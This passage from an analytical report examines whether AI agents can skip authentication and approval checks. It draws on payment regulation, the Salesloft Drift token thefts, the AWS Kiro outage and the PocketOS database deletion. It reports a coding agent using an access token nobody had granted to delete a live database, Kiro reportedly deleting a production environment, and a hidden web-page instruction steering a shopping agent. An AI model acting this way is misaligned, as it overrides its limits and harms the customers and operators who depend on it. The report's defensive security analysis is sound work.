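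Marta could instead give a mandate to one shop, and her agent might then reorder printer ink there without her. The trade association that asked the EBA about variable amounts gave a similar example, in which the merchant may debit the customer whenever a purchase takes place. But the official answer didn't rule on each example, and it excludes payments that depend on a specific action by the payer. An order from the payer's own agent looks very much like such an action. An agreement that the shop sends ink every two months would be safer.

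The new Regulation also excludes payments through a commercial agent who acts for only the buyer or only the seller and has real scope to negotiate or conclude the purchase. Lawmakers were concerned about online marketplaces that claimed to be agents for both sides, but a company that runs a shopping agent for buyers might argue that it qualifies for the exclusion. If that argument succeeded, giving the shopping agent more freedom would help take its purchases outside the Regulation, where the refund rights don't apply. The EBA has to issue guidelines on the exclusion within a year of the Regulation's entry into force.

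Fraud monitoring may also work less well on agents. Banks look for departures from a customer's usual behaviour. An agent that buys from unfamiliar shops at four in the morning could be mistaken for a thief, and a bank that gets used to such purchases could miss a real theft. The Regulation does provide, however, that an unusual payment isn't in itself a reason to suspect fraud.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

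Google published the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025, with support from more than 60 other organisations. It turns the user's instructions into mandates, here meaning digital documents with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. In the first version, a purchase with the user present works roughly like this:

1. Marta tells the agent what she wants, and the agent finds a pair of shoes.
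2. The shop signs a cart that lists the item and the price, which commits it to the offer.
3. Marta reviews the cart on her own device and signs it, creating a cart mandate.
4. The card network and issuer receive a separate payment mandate, which shows that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

If Marta won't be there for the purchase, she signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date. The agent can choose a shop and buy the shoes without her when it finds an offer that meets her conditions. The shop can verify her signature and compare the order with the mandate. The issuer can see that she was absent, and can refuse the payment or ask her to confirm it.

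A signed cart closely resembles SCA, since the signature covers one amount and one payee. But under the new Regulation, the provider that issued Marta's credentials has to apply SCA, and a digital wallet company that verifies the proofs needs an outsourcing agreement with that provider. Her signature in somebody else's software wouldn't be enough unless her bank had arranged to rely on it. The intent mandate is further from meeting the rules. When Marta signs it, the exact amount is still open and the payee may be too, so it doesn't meet the requirement for online payments, and it isn't a mandate to a merchant either.

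The signature also can't show that the agent made a sensible choice. Suppose hidden instructions on a web page lead the agent to buy €119 shoes from a fraudulent shop. The signature is genuine and the price is within the limit. Marta's bank could argue that she authorised the purchase because she gave the agent the details it used, whereas the Polish customer's payment was unauthorised because a thief used her login details. The Regulation's new refund for victims of deception wouldn't clearly help, because it covers consumers tricked by someone posing as their own bank. The Portugal Brief notes that a payment to a fake courier or investment adviser still counts as authorised.

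### What a broad agent credential lacks

The most useful restriction on Marta's phone mandate is that it names the payee. If someone inside the phone company misuses it, the money goes to the phone company, which her bank can identify and pursue. A thief gains little from a permission that can only be used to pay somebody else. The payroll agent's "payroll.write" token has no such restriction, so whoever controls the agent can redirect salaries to any account.

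A fixed amount matters less. The EBA accepts mandates that leave the amount open, and the law relies on refunds to deal with excessive charges. Refunds work because money is replaceable and the customer has eight weeks to notice. The payroll manager could restore an employee's old bank details before payday, but after payday the company would have to get the salary back from a stranger or pay it twice. If an agent emails a confidential file to an outsider, a refund can't undo the disclosure. Some software actions can be made reversible by delaying them, as when a service keeps deleted data for a few days, but the delay has to be set up beforehand.

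A bank that must refund fraud by the next business day also has a reason to monitor payments closely, even when it doesn't authenticate the payer. A company that gives an agent a broad token often has no equivalent refund requirement. The manager saves time by turning off the approval prompts, while an employee whose salary disappears has to notice the problem and get someone to fix it.

None of this rules out an exemption for a narrower agent. The payroll company could issue a token that changes one employee's details, hold the change for a day, notify the employee at the old address, and make the manager's department responsible for any loss. The manager's approval would then add much less. Shopping agents could have similar restrictions. Google's intent mandate has optional fields for listing permitted shops and requiring refundable goods. Filling in both brings it fairly close to Marta's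 phone mandate, but if they are left blank, the agent can buy from a shop that nobody has checked and that doesn't take returns.

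## Stolen application tokens: the Salesloft Drift thefts of 2025

The tokens that connect one business application to another usually have no safeguard like the named payee that protects Marta's phone mandate. In August 2025, someone used tokens stolen from the maker of a chat agent called Drift to copy customer records, and the thefts may have affected more than 700 organisations. The thief used the agent's credentials directly and didn't need to trick its language model.

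### What Drift did and why it held tokens

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It belongs to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. A sales team wants these conversations stored with its other customer records, which many companies keep in an online service called Salesforce. According to *Integration Settings, Mappings, and Errors, Oh My*, an older Drift guide for customers, Drift sends sales leads, contacts, chat activity and booked meetings to Salesforce, and on some plans it receives lists of accounts in return. Other integrations connected Drift to email and to the messaging service Slack.

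Website visitors arrive at all hours, so Drift needed access even when nobody was there to log in. An administrator at each company approved the connection once, and Drift received OAuth tokens. An access token gives access to the data and typically expires soon. A refresh token lets the software obtain new access tokens without asking the administrator again, so the connection can last until somebody cancels it. Drift stored its customers' tokens in its own cloud systems.

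### Why the tokens worked without a second factor

The administrator who approved Drift may have had to confirm the login on a phone, but Salesforce doesn't repeat that check each time Drift presents its token. In guidance from January 2024, Microsoft warned that "offline access", which lets an application keep working while the user is away, doesn't require two-factor authentication, and advised that it should rarely be approved.

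Other protections for people's accounts don't help much either. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) describes a separate campaign in which callers posing as IT support persuaded employees to approve malicious applications. The FBI warned that such an approval bypasses second factors, password resets and login monitoring. Resetting the employee's password doesn't shut out the application, because it connects with a token instead. Because Salesforce issued that token, the application's activity can look like that of a trusted integration.

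A thief with a genuine application's token has the same advantages. In July 2026, Microsoft reviewed the Drift thefts and similar attacks and found that the thieves' activity often looked just like normal integration traffic and didn't set off the usual sign-in alarms.

### From a code repository to customers' records

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, to investigate. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, from March to June 2025. The intruder downloaded material from several repositories, then got into Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. Mandiant found that the intruder had used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens, but Salesloft's published summary doesn't explain how the intruder got them.

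*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's advisory on the thefts, dates the use of the stolen tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thief exported large volumes of records and then searched them for passwords and keys to other systems. Customers sometimes paste these into support requests, so one company's records can contain credentials for another company's systems.

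The number of victims is uncertain. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* quotes Larsen as saying that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". By the time of a later CyberScoop report, nearly 40 companies had publicly disclosed that the attack affected them. When Google published its advisory in late August, Mandiant had not seen anyone use the credentials found in the stolen records.

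Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, runs network and security services for websites and published a detailed timeline. The thief entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent the next two days counting records and studying how the support team worked. On 17 August the thief copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare's staff reconstructed the events from the remaining logs. They searched the copied text, found 104 tokens for Cloudflare's own services and replaced them.

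Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, and the attacks on Salesforce accounts stopped. Cloudflare didn't learn that it was a victim until the companies notified it three days later. Salesloft had said that only customers who connected Drift to Salesforce were affected. But on 28 August Google reported that the thief had also used Drift's email tokens to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

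Logging therefore helped Cloudflare work out what it had lost, but didn't stop the theft. Narrower permissions might have reduced the damage. A token limited to the records that Drift's guide lists would have exposed contacts and chats but not support cases. An hourly limit on exported records, like the running total that brokers must keep, might also have interrupted the three-minute copy. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its integrations every week, which shortens the time a stolen secret works but wouldn't stop a three-minute theft.

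### The same attack at Okta and Zscaler

Okta, which sells login and identity software, also used Drift, and the thief had its token too. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), attempts to use the token on Okta's Salesforce account failed because Okta had set the account to accept connections only from listed network addresses, the numbers that identify where on the internet a connection comes from. The thief's address wasn't on the list.

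Okta's staff found the attempts in their logs after they heard about the thefts. The check had worked without anyone watching, whereas Knight Capital's monitoring depended on people to notice the problem and intervene.

Zscaler, another security company, had stopped using Drift in July for reasons unrelated to security, according to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*. It left the token active to make sure that nothing still depended on it, and planned to retire it by the end of August. The thief used the token to take customers' names, contact details and the text of some support cases. Salesforce alerted Zscaler a week after the thefts had ended. Zscaler revoked the token, but its chief information security officer, Sam Curry, said this "didn't really matter by that point".

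This comparison is unusually close because the same thief attacked both companies in the same period with tokens from the same supplier. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, suspects that the thief used a single script to attack all the customers. If he is right, it is less likely that the thief tried harder at Zscaler. Curry also concluded that companies should limit the addresses from which software can connect and replace tokens more often.

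The evidence that the address list protected Okta comes from Okta, which sells security products and used its post to promote an industry standard. But information from other companies makes the explanation plausible. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of addresses, and it identified as malicious both addresses the thief used to enter Cloudflare's Salesforce account. A correctly configured list at Cloudflare should therefore have blocked those connections too.

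A similar attack hit Gainsight, a supplier of customer-management software, in late 2025. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that Okta also used Gainsight and again avoided a breach. Address lists also helped detect the attack. Recorded Future's *The Salesforce-Gainsight Security Incident* reports that Salesforce discovered it on 19 November, when it noticed suspicious requests from addresses that weren't on the approved list.

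An address list is only one kind of check. Bradbury described a "short burst of attempts" by someone who didn't persist. A more determined thief might have tried to send requests through Drift's own servers, whose addresses Okta accepted. The list also can't prevent damage done by the agent itself. If a planted instruction leads the payroll agent to change an employee's bank account, the request comes from an approved address with a valid token.

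### The work of restricting addresses

CyberScoop reports that many companies don't restrict addresses because the process is manual and often laborious, and needs help from every vendor involved. Okta describes its own work on Salesforce as a "significant effort", which included making all employees connect through a company network. It also says many software providers don't offer address restrictions at all, so a customer can't solve the problem alone.

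Bradbury replied that the industry could reduce the job from days or weeks of testing to a few clicks. That depends on better tools and does not help a company that has to do the work now. Okta made a stronger argument in November, that software is easier to restrict than employees because it usually connects from a fairly fixed range of addresses, while employees connect from many places. Drift and Gainsight had both made their address ranges available before the attacks, and Salesforce already supported the restriction. Customers therefore had access to much of the information they needed to protect against these two thefts, though each still had to set up the list of allowed addresses and keep it current.

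Since the thefts, the FBI and Clari, which has merged with Salesloft, have recommended IP address restrictions. Clari calls them "simple, but highly effective" in advice to its own customers. They may be harder to apply to other agents, such as those that run on an employee's laptop or on rented servers whose addresses keep changing, because there is no short list of addresses to allow. Okta also suggests binding a token to a cryptographic key so that a stolen copy won't work elsewhere.

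The objection that checks take labour is different from the objection that they slow agents down. Most of the work is in setting up or changing the list, and a computer can compare an address with it very quickly.

### Microsoft's forgotten test application

A token can also stay valid after it is no longer needed, as Zscaler's did. An earlier intrusion at Microsoft showed that a forgotten application can keep extensive access.

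In January 2024, Microsoft (2024) disclosed that a Russian state-sponsored group it calls Midnight Blizzard had been reading some of the company's email. The group broke in during November 2023 by guessing the password of an old account in a test environment, and Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January. The victims included senior leaders and employees in cybersecurity and legal roles. The group seems to have been looking at first for information about itself.

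A more detailed report from Microsoft explains how the group got from a test account to executives' mailboxes. The account didn't require a second factor, so guessing the password was enough. The group then found and took over an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. The group created more applications and a new user account to approve them, then used the old application to give the new ones access to corporate mailboxes.

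The test account lacked a second authentication factor, an ordinary check for a person's account that Microsoft said its current policies would require. Breaking into a test account should have exposed only a test environment, but the old application's permissions made the intrusion much more serious. Microsoft found the activity by reviewing mailbox access in its logs, and promised to apply its current security standards to older systems even if this disrupted existing work.

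Another case occurred in June 2026 at Klue, a company that sells information about business competitors. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* reports that thieves used a compromised service-account credential to enter Klue's systems, stole its customers' tokens, and copied those customers' Salesforce records in bulk. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected*, drawing on one victim's account, says that the credential was created for a prototype that Klue later abandoned.

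### Was the grant itself the check?

These cases test one argument for exempting agents, which is that somebody has already checked the agent by deciding to give it access. The argument has some force in Drift's case. An administrator who could have refused the connection approved it, and Curry said that Drift had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and probably hundreds of others. If a company has already decided that Drift may read certain records, asking again each time it reads one seems pointless.

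But the administrator had decided to trust Drift, while Salesforce let anyone who presented the token read the records, unless the customer had added other restrictions. The two rules have the same effect only while Drift alone has the token. Once the thief had a copy, Salesforce could not infer from the administrator's decision that a request came from Drift.

Four months before the thefts, Opet (2025), the chief information security officer of the bank JPMorganChase, warned about this in *An open letter to third-party suppliers*. He argued that such integrations merge checking who is asking with deciding what they may do, creating "single-factor explicit trust". One of his examples was an AI calendar service with a token to read corporate email. The service could be useful, but anyone who compromised it could read confidential messages. He urged companies to reject these integrations until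 suppliers offered something better, which goes further than Okta's approach of restricting them.

Hardy's capability system can do without some later checks because its tickets are unforgeable and the operating system controls how programs obtain and use them. An outsider can't get a ticket by copying a string of characters from a supplier's database, as the thief could with Drift's tokens. Hardy's system therefore doesn't show that a grant can replace later checks when the token is as easy to copy as Drift's were.

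A grant can also be a poor guide to what should be allowed now, even if nobody steals the token. Zscaler no longer needed Drift, and Klue had abandoned its prototype, but both credentials still worked. In the Microsoft case, the intruders created the user who approved their applications, so those approvals were worthless from the start. Someone could have reviewed the old permissions, and Microsoft now offers a tool that identifies Salesforce applications inactive for at least 90 days. But a review of unused applications wouldn't have caught the theft of a token that Drift was still using every day.

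A defender of the exemption could reply that the grant was too broad, and that the administrator could have approved access only from Drift's own addresses, as Okta did. That would be a better grant, but it works only if Salesforce checks the address when someone tries to connect. Okta still didn't need a person to approve each record Drift read, or to enter a code from a phone whenever Drift connected. Its original approval could reasonably replace those checks, as long as Salesforce kept checking where the token was being used.

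## An agent with an engineer's permissions: the AWS outage of December 2025

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, failed while an AI agent was working with an AWS engineer's permissions. In the Drift thefts, an outsider used the agent's credentials, but neither Amazon nor the press has suggested that anyone stole a credential or planted an instruction in the AWS case. The outage therefore tests the argument that an agent acts as its principal and needs no checks of its own.

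### How companies check their most powerful accounts

An engineer who runs a large system can often delete databases, create accounts and switch off logging. Beyond requiring a login, many companies limit, approve and record what administrators do with such powerful accounts. These practices are called privileged-access management.

Suppose a database administrator at the payroll company needs to repair a damaged table in the live database. The password for the powerful account she needs is in a vault, a system that stores credentials and releases them on request. She logs in to the vault as herself, with a second factor, and the vault connects her to the database without showing her the password. This stops people from sharing the password, writing it down or taking it with them when they leave. If six administrators share the account, the company can also tell which of them was using it.

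Her right to use the account lasts two hours, an arrangement that security staff call just-in-time access. It expires even if nobody remembers to remove it, unlike the token Zscaler left active after it stopped using Drift. The limit also means that a thief who takes over her ordinary account outside those two hours can't do much with it.

Before the two hours begin, a colleague has to read and approve her request. Two-person approval makes fraud harder, because a dishonest administrator needs an accomplice. It can also catch an honest mistake, such as naming the wrong database. But if her request is only "repair payroll table", she can run any command once it is approved. A colleague who reviews the exact commands is more likely to spot a bad one.

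The company also records the session, either as a video of her screen or as a list of commands. A recording can't prevent damage unless someone is watching, but it discourages abuse and helps investigators.

Suppose she passes all these checks and then starts an AI agent inside the session. Every check still works as designed, but nobody examines the agent's decision. The vault has verified who she is, but not what is issuing the commands. The time limit still applies, but an agent can run far more commands in two hours than she can. Her colleague approved the repair she described, and the agent may choose a different one. The recording of the session is under her name.

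### Two accounts of the outage

The agent at AWS was Kiro, a coding tool that can also act on a user's behalf. Amazon launched it in July 2025 and sells it by subscription. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use among employees.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on the outage, citing four people familiar with it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises that report, and Amazon published a rebuttal on its site. The main points compare as follows.

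| | Financial Times, citing employees | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A misconfigured role, which was a user error |
| Part played by AI | AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions | A coincidence, since any developer tool or manual action could have done the same |
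| Extent | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use | A brief interruption to one service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Second person's approval | The engineers didn't need it, though such changes normally would | Peer review is now mandatory for production access |
| Another outage | A second one involved a different AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

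Cost Explorer shows customers what they are spending on AWS, so its failure was only an inconvenience. Amazon calls the interruption brief without saying how long it lasted, and doesn't address the reported deletion in its rebuttal. Its denial of the second event covers only AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Neither account is easy to verify. The Financial Times relied on unnamed employees, and Amazon has a commercial interest in defending its product. Amazon wrote an internal review of the outage, but The Stack points out that only about one such review a year becomes a full public report.

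The accounts don't establish whether AWS had exempted the agent from a check. If AWS already required a colleague's approval when engineers made this kind of change by hand, using Kiro let them avoid it, as the newspaper's sources describe. But Amazon lists mandatory peer review among its "additional safeguards", which may mean that engineers with this role hadn't needed approval either. In that case, the agent got no special treatment. Amazon hasn't clarified this and, as The Stack noted, didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the new rule applies to an agent's access.

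The accounts are also unclear about whether anyone approved the deletion. Amazon told The Stack that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default, and that users configure which actions it can take. So either somebody had changed the default or the engineer agreed to the deletion. One senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody was reviewing each step.

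### Amazon's reading: fix the role, whoever uses it

In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on for a limited time. Amazon told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". On this reading, the problem is that the role allowed the deletion. The engineer could have typed the same command or run an ordinary script containing it. A narrower role would have stopped the agent, the engineer and the script alike, so the company should fix the role and needn't ask what was using it.

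This view has considerable merit. Two months earlier, a 15-hour AWS outage had disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo. That failure was far more serious, and Amazon attributed it to a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget, not to an AI agent. Knight Capital's router was also conventional software, so a rule that applied only to AI agents would not have covered either failure.

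Removing a dangerous permission from a role also works when a company can't tell whether a person or an agent is acting, and so can't enforce a special rule for agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68 percent of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that Aembit, which sells access management for software and agents, commissioned the survey.

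Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It gave no figures. Even if it is right, the same role can be riskier when an agent holds it, because an agent can make many more changes. Suppose an engineer makes five changes a week to a live system and an agent makes 500, and for both, one change in 10,000 causes a serious failure. The engineer would cause one about every 38 years, and the agent about every 20 weeks. If the agent only took over the work of a hundred engineers, serious failures would be no more common than before. But if the company makes many more changes because they take less work, it needs a lower failure rate per change to stay as safe as it was.

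### The safeguards around a person

Shajari (2026) argues the opposing view, that the role was too broad for an agent even if it had been tolerable for an engineer. The argument appears in the introduction to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, a technical proposal for adjusting an agent's permissions as conditions change.

Organisations routinely give trusted employees more power than they need for everyday work. Shajari attributes this to the other controls on employees, including supervision, separation of duties and the risk of losing their job or reputation. An employee who is able and formally permitted to do something may still hold back because it seems wrong in the circumstances or because someone more senior should decide. Employees therefore do less than their written permissions allow. Replacing the employee with software, in Shajari's words,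 "changes the institutional mechanisms through which delegated authority has traditionally been made tolerable".

Deleting an environment and rebuilding it can be a sensible repair for a test system that nobody is using. An engineer considering it for a live service would probably think of the customers, and of having to explain the outage to a manager the next morning. Most engineers would at least ask a colleague first. Giving an agent the engineer's role doesn't give it this reasoning.

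Some of these controls have software equivalents. Shajari suggests that approval by an independent party can replace separation of duties, that a company can write its procedures as rules for a computer to enforce, and that a person who authorises certain actions can take the place of a supervisor. Other controls are harder to replace, because an agent has no career to protect and an organisation can't assume that the agent will recognise an exceptional situation and limit itself.

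Shajari bases this argument on how organisations work and doesn't measure how often employees hold back. Employees don't always hold back, as when Knight's staff made the firm's crisis worse by removing working code.

Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early 2026, separate from the Kiro case. Amazon said that only one involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. By this account, the mistake got through even though a person with judgement and a job to lose decided whether to act on the tool's advice. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document had first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting that was to discuss it. Amazon also denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who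 work with AI tools.

A defender of Amazon's reading could add that engineers remain accountable when they use an agent, and that the risk to their careers gives them every reason to be careful about what Kiro is allowed to do. But they exercise that caution when they hand over the task. An engineer who asks Kiro to fix a fault may have no idea that it will consider deleting the environment, and if nobody reviews the steps, the engineer has no later chance to intervene.

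The claim that an agent acts as its principal is therefore much better as a rule about responsibility than as a reason to skip checks. If an engineer gives work to an agent, it is reasonable to hold the engineer and the company responsible for the result. But what AWS has learned about the engineer's choices from interviews, training and experience is very weak evidence about the choices Kiro makes, so it can't replace a check on them.

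### What both readings recommend

Both readings would have led AWS to narrow the role and require a second person's approval, and either step might well have prevented the outage. They differ when a role is broad for a good reason, as it is for engineers who occasionally have to delete a live environment. Amazon's reading would allow an agent working for one of these engineers to have the same permission with the same peer review, while Shajari's would require the company to justify giving the agent that permission separately first.

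Sets make the difference clearer. Let U be the actions that the user may take, and B the actions that the company is willing to let an agent take for anyone. The agent may then take an action only if it belongs to

U ∩ B,

the actions that are in both sets. If B includes everything, the agent has exactly the user's permissions, as Kiro reportedly did. If B leaves out deleting live environments, the engineer can still delete one by hand and the agent can't. The limit to U is useful too, because it prevents the agent from becoming a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

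AWS's advice to its customers is closer to Shajari's position than its defence of Kiro was. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* recommends separate identities for agents and people, a cap on every agent's role, and just-in-time access with automatic removal for the most powerful operations. One common fault it lists is letting an agent take on a user's role. The agent then has all the user's permissions for the whole session, and investigators can't separate its actions from the user's. The Financial Times's sources described a very similar arrangement inside AWS.

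On 1 December 2026 AWS announced a product that gives each agent its own identity. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) quotes AWS's principle that an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for". This limits the agent to U but doesn't require a smaller B. The principle alone wouldn't have prevented the December 2025 outage, because Kiro reportedly had the same permissions as the engineer. KBY Technologies also says that an agent running under a broad role keeps that role's access, whatever its identity is called.

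A smaller B requires a system that can distinguish the agent from the person, which is difficult when both work on the same laptop. Steele (2026) demonstrates such a system for AWS in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*. Many coding agents leave identifying information, such as a session number, in the settings they pass to the programs they start. Steele's tool reads it when requesting credentials, and a recent Apple feature proves that the request comes from an unaltered copy of the tool. AWS then logs the agent's name and session alongside the engineer's name. An administrator can also write a rule that lets the engineer open certain files but denies the same request from the engineer's agent. Steele warns that an agent trying to hide could remove the identifying information, and intends the tool more to improve records than to provide tight security.

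*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes another agent used by Amazon's Kiro team, this one with narrow permissions. It investigates alarms in the systems that serve Kiro's users. It has read-only access to the AWS accounts, the system logs every step, and an engineer decides what to do about the findings. When an alarm went off at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis in under 14 minutes. Almost 97 percent of its tool calls only read information, so the restriction limits it very little. The source is a company's blog post about its own product, and the job is an easy one to restrict. The agent in December was supposed to change something, which read-only access would have prevented.

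### How much access companies give AI systems

The principal argument can justify giving an agent as much access as the person it works for, but no more. Many companies seem to go further. Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) asked security leaders how their AI systems' access compared with what a person doing the same job would get. The AI systems had more access in 70 percent of organisations, slightly more in 51 percent and significantly more in 19 percent.

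Teleport sells identity and access products for computer infrastructure, so it benefits if companies worry about over-privileged AI. A research firm it commissioned interviewed 205 people by telephone in December 2025. They worked at organisations with at least 500 employees, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* describes them as based in the United States. The survey defined AI to include chat tools, incident detection and compliance automation as well as agents. Giving an AI system more access than a person is not always a mistake, because a system that looks for intrusions may need to read every log in the company, which no single employee would.

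In its most quoted result, Teleport gives an incident rate of 76 percent for organisations whose AI systems had more access than they needed and 17 percent for those that kept to least privilege. Weighted by the 70/30 split of organisations in the earlier question, these rates average about 58 percent. That nearly matches the 59 percent of all respondents who reported a confirmed (35 percent) or suspected (24 percent) incident. So Teleport appears to have counted suspected incidents along with confirmed ones, and to have treated "more than a person" as "more than needed".

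The gap is large, but it doesn't show that excess access caused the incidents. Teleport also found an incident rate of 72 percent among organisations that were confident in their use of AI, against 33 percent among the rest. Confidence itself is unlikely to have caused the extra incidents. A more natural explanation is that confident organisations use AI more heavily and so have more chances for something to go wrong. If heavy users also give their AI systems more access, heavy use would account for some of the difference between 76 and 17 percent.

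AWS's guidance suggests one way that agents end up with so many permissions. An agent gets an "access denied" error, and someone adds the missing permission so the work can continue, without asking whether the agent should be doing that work. Each addition is small, and no single review covers the total. Companies that review agents' permissions once a year, as they do for employees, may be too slow, because an agent's tools and instructions can change much more often than a person's job does.

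In a survey by Palo Alto Networks (2026), which sells security products, 96 percent of respondents reported that human users, too, had access far beyond what their roles required. This supports Amazon's advice to fix the roles. It also means that an agent limited to its user's access will often start with far more than it needs.

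## A deletion delayed for people and instant for software: PocketOS and Railway

At AWS, Kiro reportedly had an engineer's permissions because the company treated it as an extension of the engineer. In April 2026, an AI agent at PocketOS, a much smaller company, found an access token that nobody had given it and used it to delete the company's live database. PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, gave people who deleted data through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion. But the agent used Railway's programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately.

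### The deletion and the recovery

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its data on a Railway volume, a storage disk attached to an application. Its customers used the production environment, and the company tested changes in a separate staging environment.

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. According to Crane, this is what happened on Friday 24 April:

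1. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging.
2. The agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It sent Railway a single request containing the token, the command "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID. Railway didn't ask for confirmation.
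5. Nine seconds later the production database and its backups were gone.

Railway confirms the main facts. In a post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reproduces the same request and agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine.

The agent's reasons are less certain. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume's ID. A language model writes such an explanation after the event, so this one, which Crane calls a confession, may not describe what produced the action. The guess is at least plausible, since the request specified a volume but no environment.

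Euronews (2026) describes an outage of more than 30 hours. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings made since then from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps its own disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. But Crane had good reason to think they were gone. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and its *Backups* page still does. More than a day after the deletion, Railway couldn't tell Crane whether recovery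 was possible.

### Why the website waited and the programming interface didn't

Railway had built its safeguard against this kind of accident. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an earlier post by Abdelwahab, describes how customers delete a volume in the dashboard, the website where they manage their applications. The person must be an administrator and must pass a second authentication factor if the account has one. Railway then marks the volume for deletion, emails the administrators and waits 48 hours, during which anyone with the right access can cancel.

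The programming interface had a simpler rule, which Abdelwahab summarises as "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs" (a mutation is a command that changes something). Deployment scripts relied on this. A script might create a temporary database for a test and delete it ten minutes later, with nobody present to click a button. The script's author chose the deletion in advance and probably tested it, so a two-day wait would add little safety.

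That argument is reasonable for a script, but the exemption applied to everything that used the interface, including an agent that had made up its plan moments earlier. A request could also easily miss the safeguard, as code in Abdelwahab's earlier post shows. The function delays deleting a volume only if the request asks for a delay, identifies a user and refers to a change prepared for review. Otherwise, it deletes the volume immediately.

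Railway treated logins similarly. Its *Changelog #0273* (2026) announced in January that administrators could require a second factor from every team member. The same announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *Railway Release Notes*, adds that API tokens "remain unaffected".

The delay depended on the interface, not on who was using it. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a customer trying to fix a database with two conflicting volumes used the same command and deleted the wrong one, according to *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's forum. The post doesn't mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the interface "bypasses this safeguard" and that the deletion was permanent.

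Railway therefore knew about the gap. In early April, Railway (2026) had added a 48-hour delay to a command that deletes whole projects, but not to "volumeDelete". Within a week of the PocketOS deletion, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same delay for volumes deleted through the interface. Railway also began delaying the deletion of their backups. The speed of the change suggests that Railway had been deleting volumes immediately more out of habit than necessity, although some customers may have had to adjust their scripts.

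### What the token could do

Crane says PocketOS created the token only to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach an application. Railway says the token had access to the whole account. Both can be true, because a token can allow more than its creator intended to use it for. Abdelwahab concedes that the screen for creating tokens "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

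Railway offers four levels of access. The table applies the descriptions in Railway's *Public API* documentation to the agent's request.

| Level | What it reaches | Would it have blocked the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the user's account | No. PocketOS's token was at this level. |
| Workspace token | One workspace, which can hold many projects | No, if the production database was in that workspace |
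| Project token | One environment in one project | Yes, if the token was for staging. Probably not, if it was for production. |
| OAuth | Whatever the user approves for an outside application | Yes, if the user left out the production project or allowed only viewing |

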